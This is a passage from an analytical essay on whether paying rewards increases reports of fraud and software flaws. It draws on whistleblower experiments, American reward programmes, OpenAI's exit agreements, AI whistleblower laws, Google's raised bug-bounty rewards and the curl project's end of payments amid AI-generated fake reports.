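The reward for reporting the large fraud more than makes up for the lost sense of duty, but the small one falls below the minimum and earns no reward, so nothing offsets the loss. Lowering the minimum would help, but doubling the reward would not, since the small fraud would still earn nothing.

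A threshold also gives people a reason to wait. Participants in the experiment thought that, if the scheme had a threshold, the whistleblower would be more likely to delay reporting so that the fraud could grow. Suppose a fraud stands at $700,000 and grows by $100,000 a month, and the scheme pays 10% of any fraud that reaches $1 million. An employee who reports today earns nothing, but would earn $100,000 by waiting three months, while the victims lost another $300,000.

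The evidence for this is fairly thin. Participants predicted what somebody else would do, and people may overestimate how much others care about money. The result could also arise because a $1 million minimum suggests to employees that the authorities don't care about smaller frauds, rather than because employees lose their sense of duty. If so, stating plainly that every report is welcome might solve the problem without changing the reward.

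Still, the two experiments disagree less than they seem to. Both found that people expect to report, or expect others to report, more often when the report will earn money. Butler and colleagues had no unpaid category of wrongdoing, so they could not have found what Berger and colleagues found. Together, the experiments suggest that a reward increases reporting of the cases it covers and may reduce reporting of the cases it leaves out. This matters for AI bounties because most of them also have thresholds.

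### What the wider research adds

Most experiments on whistleblower rewards have found positive effects. *Examining incentive contracts for whistleblowing intentions* (Barros, 2024) reviewed 35 papers published between 2006 and 2023. Of the results on monetary rewards, 76% were positive, 20% were not statistically significant and 8% were negative. These add up to more than 100% because one mixed result was counted twice.

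That tally is a rough guide at best, because it gives a small survey the same weight as a large experiment and nearly all the papers measured what people said they would do. It also obscures the cases in which rewards backfired. Barros counts the study by Berger and colleagues as simply positive, and records no significant effect for the part of Fiorin's experiment in which paid employees reported less than unpaid ones. We can conclude from the tally that rewards usually raise people's stated willingness to report, but not how often a badly designed reward lowers it.

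Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, considers the same literature divided on whether crowding out occurs. Several studies found it under particular conditions, but Iwasaki considers it manageable because those studies also proposed remedies. However, proposing a remedy doesn't mean it has been tested, and programmes with high thresholds are still common.

### Results from the American programmes

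Evidence from real cases doesn't rely on imagined choices, but it covers only the frauds that somebody exposed. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 securities lawsuits against large American companies. Butler and colleagues report that, in this study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in sectors where the False Claims Act offered them a reward, and 14% elsewhere. But the sectors may differ in other ways. For example, staff at a company that bills the government may have better documents to prove a fraud.

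A later study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, comes closer to isolating the effect of the money. It uses appeals-court rulings that strengthened the financial incentives under the False Claims Act in some parts of the country. After these rulings, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits. The government investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and more of them, as a share, ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted false or trivial claims, the share that the government joined should have fallen.

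In 2014, Britain's financial regulators told Parliament that there was no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. Butler and colleagues call this incorrect, and the lawsuits support them. Iwasaki cites a review by Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo, which similarly found that well-designed American programmes had brought in more and better information, with little sign of a problem with false claims. Spagnolo also co-wrote the laboratory study, so the two verdicts are not fully independent.

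By September 2024, the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2011, including a single award of $279 million. In the year to September 2024, whistleblowers filed 979 lawsuits under the False Claims Act, and the government recovered about $2.4 billion from lawsuits of this kind.

The number of tips has also grown, from about 4,000 in 2015 to almost 25,000 in the 2024 financial year, though two people sent more than 14,000 of that year's tips. The SEC doesn't pay for tips that produce no results, so the surge did not add to its awards, but its staff still had to sort through the tips. Paying only for results limits spending on awards much more effectively than it limits the time staff spend on triage.

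### Do outside rewards drain inside reporting?

Companies have a different objection to government rewards, which is that they encourage employees to bypass internal reporting. An employee who tells the compliance office about a problem may see it fixed within a week, and then have nothing left to report to the SEC for a reward. The same employee might earn a fortune by saying nothing at work and going to the regulator. Iwasaki distinguishes this worry from crowding out, because the employee's sense of duty may be as strong as ever, but reporting internally now means giving up a possible reward.

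Iwasaki tested the worry with a vignette survey of American adults, who imagined working for a car maker that secretly sold cars with illegal emissions. In the scenario, they could report internally at once but needed up to a month to gather enough evidence for the authorities. Iwasaki used a standard test of how people divide money with a stranger to sort participants into prosocial types, who care about the total for both, and individualistic types, who care mainly about their own share.

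Among prosocial participants, 61.1% said they would always report internally, even if that meant losing the outside reward, compared with 45.5% of individualistic participants. Of those who would not have gone to the authorities without payment, 73% said they would for $200,000.

Iwasaki concludes that critics exaggerate how much rewards draw people away from internal reporting. The figures also support a less optimistic reading, since 38.9% of the prosocial group and more than half of the individualistic group did not say they would report internally whatever the reward. Because the rewards were hypothetical, participants may also have overstated their willingness to turn them down.

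The SEC's rules offer a better reply to the worry, because they remove much of the financial reason to skip internal reporting. An employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days is treated as having gone to the SEC on the earlier date, and so doesn't lose priority to someone who went straight to the regulator. If the company investigates and passes the results to the SEC, the employee can get credit for what the company found. Using the internal channel can also increase the award. The SEC has reported that about four-fifths of the insiders who won awards had first raised the matter internally or knew that their superiors were aware of it. But that figure covers only winners, so it leaves out people who skipped the internal channel and won nothing.

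Very large rewards could also reduce reporting by discouraging managers from sharing information. Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng built a mathematical model of a manager who learns of a defect and must decide whether to tell a worker who could fix it. As McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* explains, moderate rewards do no harm in the model. When rewards are very large, the worker would rather report the defect than repair it, so the manager stops sharing information. Reports then fall because fewer people know about defects. No data yet show that managers behave this way. But AI developers already restrict access to their most sensitive work for security reasons, so a manager who wanted to withhold information from a safety researcher could cite security as the reason.

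### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years OpenAI gave departing staff a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees this equity was worth far more than their salary.

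In terms of Bénabou and Tirole's model, the agreement added a large cost to speaking. Someone with $1 million in vested equity would have needed a reward of that size or a very strong conscience to outweigh it. Employees could still raise concerns with managers while they worked there. The main damage was that, once they left, the public and other developers could not hear what they thought had gone wrong.

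Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign, believing that this meant giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. In the model, giving up that much money is strong evidence of sincerity, and his warnings about the company received wide attention. But very few people will speak up if they must be willing to lose most of their wealth to do so.

OpenAI changed course within days of the report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

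In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements, to set up anonymous reporting channels and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. The letter did not ask for rewards. In July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also made staff give up their right to government whistleblower awards. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to contact the agency. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. In October, it published a policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline.

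### Whistleblower laws for AI staff

California turned some of these demands into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the models that need the most computing power from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers, or using contracts to stop them from reporting. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists or the public.

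The Act protects two kinds of report. An employee may report that the developer has broken the Act, for example by ignoring the safety framework that large developers must publish and follow. An engineer who knows that a colleague skipped a promised safety test would probably be protected in reporting it. An employee may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

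The catastrophic-risk definition sets a threshold for protection, not payment. If Berger and colleagues are right about how people respond to thresholds, an employee who finds a danger to ten people may decide it is not worth reporting. Nobody has tested whether thresholds for protection have this effect. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report other kinds of lawbreaking, but such a danger may not involve any lawbreaking.

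SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude red teamers and raters on contract, as well as independent bug reporters. As introduced in Congress by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover independent contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports of security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers. People who suffer retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive also protects contractors and their staff.

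None of these three measures pays a reward. Double back pay compensates employees for retaliation, so those who suffer none get nothing. An AI employee who wants a reward has to find a safety problem that is also a fraud. If a company told investors that a model had passed tests it had failed, the SEC might pay for the tip. If it told a government customer the same thing, the False Claims Act might apply. The existing rewards therefore give AI employees a reason to look for lies about safety, but no extra reason to report dangers that nobody has lied about.

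Protection can also affect the accuracy of reports. SB 53 and the federal bill both protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they are wrong. In a laboratory experiment, Muehlheusser and co-authors compared this kind of protection with a stricter kind that depended on the facts. Protecting reasonable belief produced more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones, and the fraudulent reports made prosecutors less inclined to investigate. Stricter protection eased the problem, but it would be risky in AI because an employee often can't prove that a model is dangerous without access to tests that the company controls.

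SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. Whether these requirements lead to more honest reporting may depend on what the company does with the reports. An experiment with 354 participants in Jena and Munich shows how a weak channel can go wrong. Participants in groups of three repeatedly chose between a safe option and one that paid 50% more but carried a small risk of wiping out the whole group's earnings. In some groups, members could pay a small fee to report anyone who took the risk, and the offender then had an even chance of losing the bonus.

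With this weak channel, people took the risky option 56% of the time, compared with 42% when there was no channel and no penalty. The difference was just short of statistical significance. Participants reported only about one in ten risky choices. The researchers then ran further sessions with 60 people in which every report led to a heavy penalty. Risky choices became rare, and participants reported 19 of the 44 that occurred. The fee for reporting was the same as before and there was still no reward, so only the consequences for the person reported had changed.

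## Google triples its top bug rewards

Bug bounties are a closer match for AI flaw reporting than whistleblower rewards are, because people who hunt for software flaws don't have to inform on a colleague. The companies that pay them also keep records of what they report, so researchers can study real reports instead of asking people to imagine a reward.

Google has run a bounty for its web services since November 2010. It barely changed the rewards between 2013 and July 2024, when it more than tripled the largest one, from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used Google's internal records to study how bug hunters responded. Hunters found more of the most valuable bugs after the increase, but there was no firm evidence that the higher rewards increased the total number of bugs found.

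### What Google changed

The reward for a flaw depends on what an attacker could do with it and which product it affects. Google ranks its products in tiers. The top tier, Tier 0, covers products where a serious flaw could let an attacker take over a user's account. The lowest tier covers low-priority sites and some companies Google has bought. The table shows some rewards before and after the change.

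| What an attacker could do | Top tier, before | Top tier, after | Lowest tier, before | Lowest tier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands on Google's servers | $31,337 | $101,010 | $1,337–$5,000 | $1,337–$5,000 |
| Get unrestricted access to files or a database | $13,337 | $75,000 | $1,337–$5,000 | $1,337–$5,000 |
| Run code in a victim's browser or app | $7,500 | $20,000 | $100 | $200 |

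Wang and colleagues describe rewards in the lowest tier as unchanged. That is nearly right, since the ones that doubled were still only $200.

Google engineers Sam Erb and Krzysztof Kotowicz announced the increase. They said bugs were taking "much longer" to find because Google's systems had become more secure, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*. Google also began adjusting rewards for the quality of the report. Under the rules it published after the change, an exceptional report earns 1.5 times the reward and a poor one earns half. An exceptional report must explain the underlying cause and propose a fix. The top reward can therefore reach $151,515.

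### How the researchers measured the response

The records run from January 2023 to December 2024, covering 18 months before the increase and six months after it. They include 957 bugs from 487 people in the affected programmes. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used 367 bugs from 199 people in two Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed the same, one for ways of abusing Google's products and one for open-source software. Google paused the open-source programme in October 2026 after a surge in AI submissions, as Poireault reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

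In this study, a "bug" is a distinct vulnerability that Google's engineers accepted as real, with duplicates merged. Most reports never led to one. The study therefore measures how many real flaws Google learned about, which matters most to the company. It doesn't give the share of reports that were confirmed, so its figures would not show whether the number of worthless reports had doubled after July 2024.

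The simplest test compares the average number of bugs a month before and after the reward increase, but a steady upward trend can look like a response to the reward. If the monthly count had risen by one each month for the whole two years, the average for the last six months would be 12 higher than the average for the first 18, even though the trend hadn't changed in July.

A regression discontinuity deals with this problem. It fits one trend line to the months before the change and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between them at the moment of the change. In the invented example, the gap would be zero. The method works best when people respond at once, but a hunter who starts looking in July may find nothing until October. So Wang and colleagues also tested whether the second line was steeper than the first.

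Their other main measure was elasticity, the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in reward. They defined the reward as the average amount Google paid per bug, because reviewers set each payment and use the posted amounts only as a starting point.

### More valuable bugs, and perhaps more bugs

After Google raised the rewards, the affected programmes received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of roughly 35%. The comparison programmes went from 14.9 to 16.5 bugs a month, a change that could be due to chance.

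The regression discontinuity did not confirm that the higher rewards caused the rise in the total. If the higher rewards had no effect, chance alone would produce a jump at least as large as the estimated one about 27% of the time. With only six months of data after the change, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, with similar rewards and its own publicity, which may have drawn in reports that the July increase would not have. Wang and colleagues counted the two bounties together because they had been one programme until then. When they left out cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the total before the split, the number of bugs no longer rose. However, Google gave some of its best hunters a large grant in December, which took them away from ordinary bounty work on its other products. Wang and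 colleagues excluded all bugs from grants and special events, so the grant may have hidden part of the response to the July increase.

The evidence is better for the most valuable bugs, whose numbers rose even when the cloud products are excluded. Top-tier bugs increased from 0.33 to 3.33 a month. High-merit bugs, which Google's reviewers marked as coming from exceptionally good reports, increased from 1.50 to 4.67 a month. In an earlier version of the paper, which used simpler regressions, top-tier bugs jumped in July and then rose faster than before. High-merit bugs rose faster but didn't jump, as one would expect if good reports take months of work.

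The elasticity for high-merit bugs is easy to work out by hand. The monthly number rose by

$$\frac{4.67 - 1.50}{1.50} = 2.11,$$

or 211%, while the average payment for these bugs rose by 157%. The elasticity is $211/157 = 1.34$, so a 10% increase in payment went with about 13% more high-merit bugs. The corresponding figure for high-severity bugs, those that allow the most damaging attacks, is only 2.4%.

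| Type of bug | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High severity | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The intervals are wide because valuable bugs are rare. The monthly averages imply six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. For high-merit bugs, the totals are 27 and 28. A few more or fewer bugs would change the elasticities a great deal. The intervals for high-merit and high-severity bugs also overlap, so the true difference between their elasticities may be much smaller than the estimates of 1.34 and 0.24 suggest.

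The average payment is also an imperfect measure of what Google offered, because it depends on which bugs were reported. In the comparison programmes, it rose by 76%, from about $1,783 to $3,142, although the posted rewards had not changed. Presumably the bugs reported were worth more. The same could have happened in the affected programmes, in which case the elasticities partly reflect which bugs were reported and not just how hunters responded to the offer.

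The new quality bonus makes the result for high-merit bugs harder to interpret. A hunter who had already found a flaw could now earn 50% more by explaining its cause and proposing a fix, so some of the increase may come from better reports of bugs that Google would have heard about anyway. Reviewers, who now had to judge quality for every payment, might also have given the high-merit label more readily.

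Better reports are still useful because engineers can act on them sooner. In the wider research on motivation, incentives predicted the quantity of people's work better than its quality. Paying for quality directly may address that weakness, since Google did so and the reports it received seem to have improved. A flat fee per bug probably wouldn't have the same effect.

Google's extra spending on top-tier bugs was modest. The average payment for one rose from $7,417 to $16,626, and its monthly bill for them went from about $2,500 to $55,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional top-tier bug cost roughly $17,600. That figure includes the extra money paid for bugs that hunters would have reported at the old rates, but not the cost of higher rewards in other tiers.

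How long such a response lasts is less clear. The total kept growing in 2025, but top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters may have found many of the easier ones in late 2024. They had no data on how many bugs there were to find, so they can't say whether the higher rewards permanently raised the rate of discovery or mainly led hunters to find bugs sooner.

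### Who responded to the money

An increase in valuable bugs could come from existing hunters or new ones. Wang and colleagues defined veterans as people who had submitted at least one report before the rewards increased, and newcomers as people who submitted their first report afterwards.

Veterans found fewer bugs in total after July 2024, but some hunters always lose interest or move on, and the decline was no larger than usual. They also found more top-tier and high-merit bugs than before, most likely because they moved their effort to the targets whose rewards had gone up.

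The number of newcomers each month stayed roughly flat through the end of 2024, and the great majority never found a real bug. The increase in bugs from newcomers came from a small group rather than one exceptional person. Members of this group were unusually productive in their first six months.

The records don't show why these people were so productive. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, or worked harder because the rewards were larger. They may also have come from other companies' bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues knew of no other large programme that had raised its rewards in the same period, so Google's offer had become more attractive by comparison. If the best newcomers came from other programmes, Google gained partly by drawing them away from other companies, and each company might have gained much less if all had raised their rewards at once.

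More newcomers did arrive in 2025. This could be a delayed response to the rewards, but AI tools had also made bug hunting easier by then, and the data can't separate the two effects.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing hunters into two types. Professional researchers treat bug hunting as a significant activity and often as a source of income. They compare rewards and may switch products or companies when one starts paying more. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product for something else, or hunt as a hobby. They need enough money to make reproducing and documenting the flaw worthwhile, but anything above that makes little difference to them. Because most participants are incidental, a large response from a few professionals can leave the number of participants almost unchanged.

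This explanation fits the results, but Wang and colleagues did not test it. The records don't include anyone's job, income or reasons for reporting, so the two types are an inference from how many bugs people found.

### What bug hunters say about their motives

Surveys can fill part of this gap. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) first asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their work. They then asked 159 hunters to rate the importance of these items and interviewed 24 people in more depth.

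From the ratings they calculated a score for each benefit of bug hunting. The scores have a simple meaning. If one benefit scores $\pi_j$ and another $\pi_k$, the estimated chance that a hunter rates the first above the second is

$$\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_j + \pi_k}.$$

Money scored highest at 0.191, followed by learning (0.170) and enjoyment (0.140). Altruism scored 0.062 and reputation 0.048. These scores mean that a hunter has about a 53% chance of ranking money above learning, but a 75% chance of ranking it above altruism and an 80% chance of ranking it above reputation.

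Money matters most, but not by much. Eight of the 24 interviewees said something else mattered more to them. One looked for programmes that paid nothing because bugs were easier to find in them, and another reported flaws with or without a reward because they wanted to make companies secure.

Many of the hunters also resemble the incidental type. More than half of those who rated the benefits spent less than ten hours a week on bounties, and of the 115 who reported their bounty income, 33 earned less than $1,000 a year. The interviews suggest why raising the top rewards would affect some people and not others. Three hunters who specialised in severe bugs wanted large rewards for those and cared less about the rest. Three others looked mainly at the payments for minor and moderate bugs because they didn't expect to find a critical one.

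Bénabou and Tirole's model relies on image motivation to explain why payment can backfire. If hunters care little about their reputation, as the low score suggests, payment has little image motivation to weaken. But people may not admit, or realise, that they want admiration. The sample is also poorly suited to detecting crowding out. Most of the 159 probably came from a list of people who had recently published bug reports on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, the two largest bounty platforms. Anyone who had stopped reporting because the money put them off would be missing from that list.

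### No visible loss of casual reporters

Wang and colleagues found no sign that the larger rewards drove casual reporters away. These reporters had the least to gain from the new rates, so they should have been the first to leave if large rewards had made bug reporting look mercenary. The flow of newcomers held steady, and the decline among veterans was ordinary. The number of bugs in the lowest tier, where rewards had hardly changed, rose slightly, although the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. The shift of effort towards better-paid bugs did not noticeably reduce the number in this tier.

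Google's rules may have helped. Bug hunters get public credit on a leaderboard. Those who don't want the money, such as casual reporters who dislike being paid, can give it to charity, and Google usually doubles the donation. A similar option restored women's willingness to give blood in Mellström and Johannesson's experiment.

Still, this study tested higher payments and had no unpaid condition. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the most damaging step can be from no reward to a small one, and Google took that step in 2010. The records Wang and colleagues used to identify newcomers go back only to 2018. Volunteers who objected to being paid could have left years earlier, and the hunters who remained would be those least likely to mind a raise. The results are therefore useful to a company that already runs a bounty and is deciding how much to pay, but they are much weaker evidence about what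 happens when a company starts paying people who used to report for nothing.

All six authors have Google affiliations, and one, Kotowicz, helped announce the increase. Outsiders can't check the results because the records are confidential. The paper includes findings that weaken its case, such as a total that stays flat when cloud bugs are excluded, which is some reassurance that the authors weren't looking only for a success.

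The records also contain only what hunters chose to send, so they can't show whether anyone held back a flaw. Google's rules give hunters reasons to report promptly. Only the first person to report a bug earns the reward, and reviewers base the payment on the worst damage they think the bug could do, even if the hunter hasn't recognized it. A hunter therefore gains less by waiting than an employee whose reward depends on a fraud growing past $1 million. But brokers, who sometimes buy flaws for people who want to exploit them, can offer far more than Google for the few kinds they want, and a bug sold to a broker never appears in the records.

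Two of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they might not report a possible bug if they expected an argument about whether the programme covered it. Hunters rated slow or missing replies as the biggest problem with bounties, closely followed by unexpectedly low rewards and other disappointing decisions. When choosing a programme, they cared more about the range of products and flaws it covered than the size of its rewards. A company that wants to hear about more flaws may therefore gain as much from widening its programme's coverage and replying promptly as from raising its top reward, though nobody has compared these approaches directly.

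## The curl project stops paying for bug reports

Google's higher rewards brought in more valuable bugs in 2024. Over the next year, AI chatbots made it almost effortless to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and open bounties gave people a reason to send one. The best-documented case is curl, an open-source tool with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and online services. The project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on the reports since then.

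### The bounty and the false reports

curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk Stenberg gave that February. For years the bounty worked well. By the time of Stenberg's announcement, *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. More than 15% of reports used to be real. In 2025 the confirmed rate fell below 5%.

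In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) counted three or four reports a week, which was few by later standards. A team of seven maintainers handled them, but assessing one report could take several maintainers from a few hours to a few days. In May 2025, for example, someone reported a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included what looked like a working demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The function it described did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

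He tried other remedies before giving up on rewards. When he required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, a few did, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public worked a little better. But they could still hope for a $10,000 reward, which he believed was their motive. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to invent flaws.

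### More reports and better ones

At first Stenberg doubted that ending the rewards had made much difference. By 12 February the number of reports had fallen, but he could not tell why, because curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) told subscribers to his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, that some AI-written junk had already turned up on GitHub too.

The maintainers were disappointed with GitHub's reporting system, so in March they went back to HackerOne, still without offering rewards. The fake reports did not return in large numbers. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg described about twice as many reports as in 2025, with 15–16% of them confirmed. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use.

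The table shows what this meant for the maintainers in a typical week. The 2025 figures are calculated from 3.5 reports a week with 5% confirmed, and the spring 2026 figures from twice as many reports with 15.5% confirmed.

| | 2025, with rewards | Spring 2026, without |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 3.5 | 7 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Other reports | 3.3 | 5.9 |

On these figures, curl learned of about six times as many vulnerabilities. It also had to handle nearly twice as many reports that did not describe a vulnerability. Many of those were still useful, since about 43% of reports in 2026 described real bugs that did not affect security.

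The maintainers' workload stayed heavy even as reports became more accurate. They can close a fake report once they recognize it, but a real one needs a patch, a public advisory and a new release. According to Stenberg's email of 18 May 2026, curl received 18 reports on one day that month, as many as it used to get in two months. In *The pressure* (2026), published a week later, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

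So the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg expected a backlog when they reopened, but wrote in an email on 14 August 2026 that the flow of reports was still rather low. The maintainers had caught only one AI-written fake, and they banned its sender.

The missing backlog is odd, because about 30 reports should have been waiting if people had kept finding flaws at the spring rate and saved them up. Other security teams that Stenberg belongs to saw little let-up in July. People may have turned to other projects, or they may have found flaws in curl and never got round to reporting them. In the second case, the pause made reporting less complete, and a count of incoming reports can't show that.

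The lull did not last. In September a researcher at Anthropic reported the first high-severity flaw in curl since 2023, and the maintainers brought forward their next release to fix it. That release, on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities in all, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Within days, about ten new reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's email of 24 October 2026.

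The maintainers responded by requiring people to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub from 26 October, keeping only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hoped that outsiders would help to assess the reports and check the fixes, but accepted that attackers would also have longer to exploit the flaws. The change greatly increased the reach of honest reporting without any payment. It may also have brought in some help. By late November curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and Stenberg suggested in an email of 21 November 2026 that the public reports gave newcomers more places to start.

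The project also joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), one of the remaining four was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. By then the maintainers had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% confirmed rate for this batch isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% in the spring.

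As of 5 December 2026, curl had 19 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, due four days later. The scanner had just sent another 25 findings, which the maintainers put off until after the release. Stenberg wrote in an email that day that reports were still plentiful, but harder to count now that most went to GitHub.

### Did ending the payments improve the reports?

Within a few weeks, curl stopped paying for bug reports, changed platforms twice and began to receive reports from people with better AI tools. Of these changes, the platform moves explain the least about the drop in fake reports. If the move to GitHub had kept the fakes away in February, they should have returned when curl went back to HackerOne in March.

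Better tools are the obvious explanation for the volume of reports. AI-driven reporting took off across HackerOne in February 2026, the month after curl's last payments, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). By March, submissions to the platform had risen 76% in a year, HackerOne reported, and in the third quarter they were 130% above the year before. Reports also surged at organisations that went on paying, so the end of curl's payments is unlikely to explain most of its increase, although in Bénabou and Tirole's model withdrawing a payment can bring back volunteers whom the money had put off.

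The improvement in quality is harder to explain. In April, Stenberg asked on social media whether other open-source projects had seen the same rise in good reports, and people from 27 projects said they had. At least one, the web browser Firefox, was still paying. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) kept the rewards but raised the standard for the quality and novelty of reports. Stenberg called the poll unscientific and did not say which of the other projects paid, but Firefox's experience suggests that a project could get better reports in 2026 without ending its bounty.

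Elastic's experience was worse. Its Python client for Elasticsearch is on Stenberg's list, but the company, which also runs a paid bounty, saw a huge increase in AI-generated reports in the first half of 2026. Elastic said its analysts spent most of their time on reports they later closed as not applicable or merely informative.

There is also some evidence that the money mattered. Across HackerOne, where many programmes pay, about a quarter of findings were confirmed as exploitable, and this share held steady during the surge, while curl's confirmed rate tripled. When Google paused part of its open-source bounty in October, it said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, yet curl was receiving hardly any fakes at the time. If better tools alone had got rid of bad reports, Google should have benefited too. The comparison is loose, though, because curl's rate had further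 to recover and each organisation decides for itself what counts as valid.

Projects that pay nothing can also attract bad reports. After Stenberg's February talk, an audience member said that their project had never had a bounty and had still seen such reports rise by 600%. So the most likely explanation is that better tools brought most of the extra reports, and that better tools and the end of the rewards both reduced the fakes. It is not known how much of the reduction came from each.

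The number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose after January, when it should have fallen if honest reporters had mainly wanted the money. That is encouraging, because the Haifa day-care experiment raised the worry that ending a payment leaves people less willing to help than they were before it began. But curl's new reporters are not necessarily volunteers. Anthropic pays its researchers, and a company that sells AI scanning tools can advertise the flaws it finds in famous software. Stenberg's figures also don't track individuals, so they would not show whether some of curl's regular reporters had left. And Lee notes that reports rose fastest in programmes that cover open-source code, so curl might have received even more if it had kept paying.

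### Node.js and Google

A bounty costs more when reports improve, because more of them earn rewards. In an email of 5 June 2026, Stenberg projected that curl would publish about 60 vulnerabilities that year. At the old average of $1,150, rewards would have come to about $69,000, compared with roughly $15,000 a year while the bounty ran. Even at the $500 minimum, they would have come to $30,000.

This may be part of what happened to the Internet Bug Bounty, a pool of donations that paid for reports of flaws in open-source software. It paused its payouts in March 2026, and in an email of 11 April 2026 Stenberg linked the decision to the flood of good reports. Node.js, which lets developers run JavaScript outside a web browser, had relied on the pool since 2016 and had no budget to replace it. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* told researchers that they could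 still report flaws in the same way but would no longer be paid.

The effect of ending rewards at Node.js is hard to isolate because its maintainers had already restricted who could report. Node.js would otherwise be a better test than curl, since its maintainers didn't choose when rewards ended and the reporting channel stayed the same. Between 15 December and 15 January, while rewards were still on offer, they received more than 30 reports, compared with a usual six or seven a month, according to NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*. They then began to require a record of good reports on HackerOne. Any improvement after March could therefore be a result of that rule, of better AI tools or of the end of rewards.

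Google went further than curl by refusing reports as well as payment. Since 1 October 2026, its open-source bounty has not accepted reports of vulnerabilities in the software itself, though it still accepts reports of supply-chain problems, such as ways to tamper with the code before it reaches users. Poireault reported that the bounty had paid between $100 and $31,337. Google promised an update in early 2027 and meanwhile pointed researchers to its other bounties, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) adds that researchers can still report some flaws affecting Google's cloud products to its cloud bounty.

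Google's choice poses a greater risk to honest reporting than curl's. curl lost only the people who wouldn't report without a reward, while Google also turned away people who would have reported a flaw for free. Paying for improvements is appealing because very few people who report flaws to curl ever help fix them, but someone still has to check whether a proposed fix works, and AI can write plausible patches as easily as plausible reports.

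### The arithmetic of a careless report

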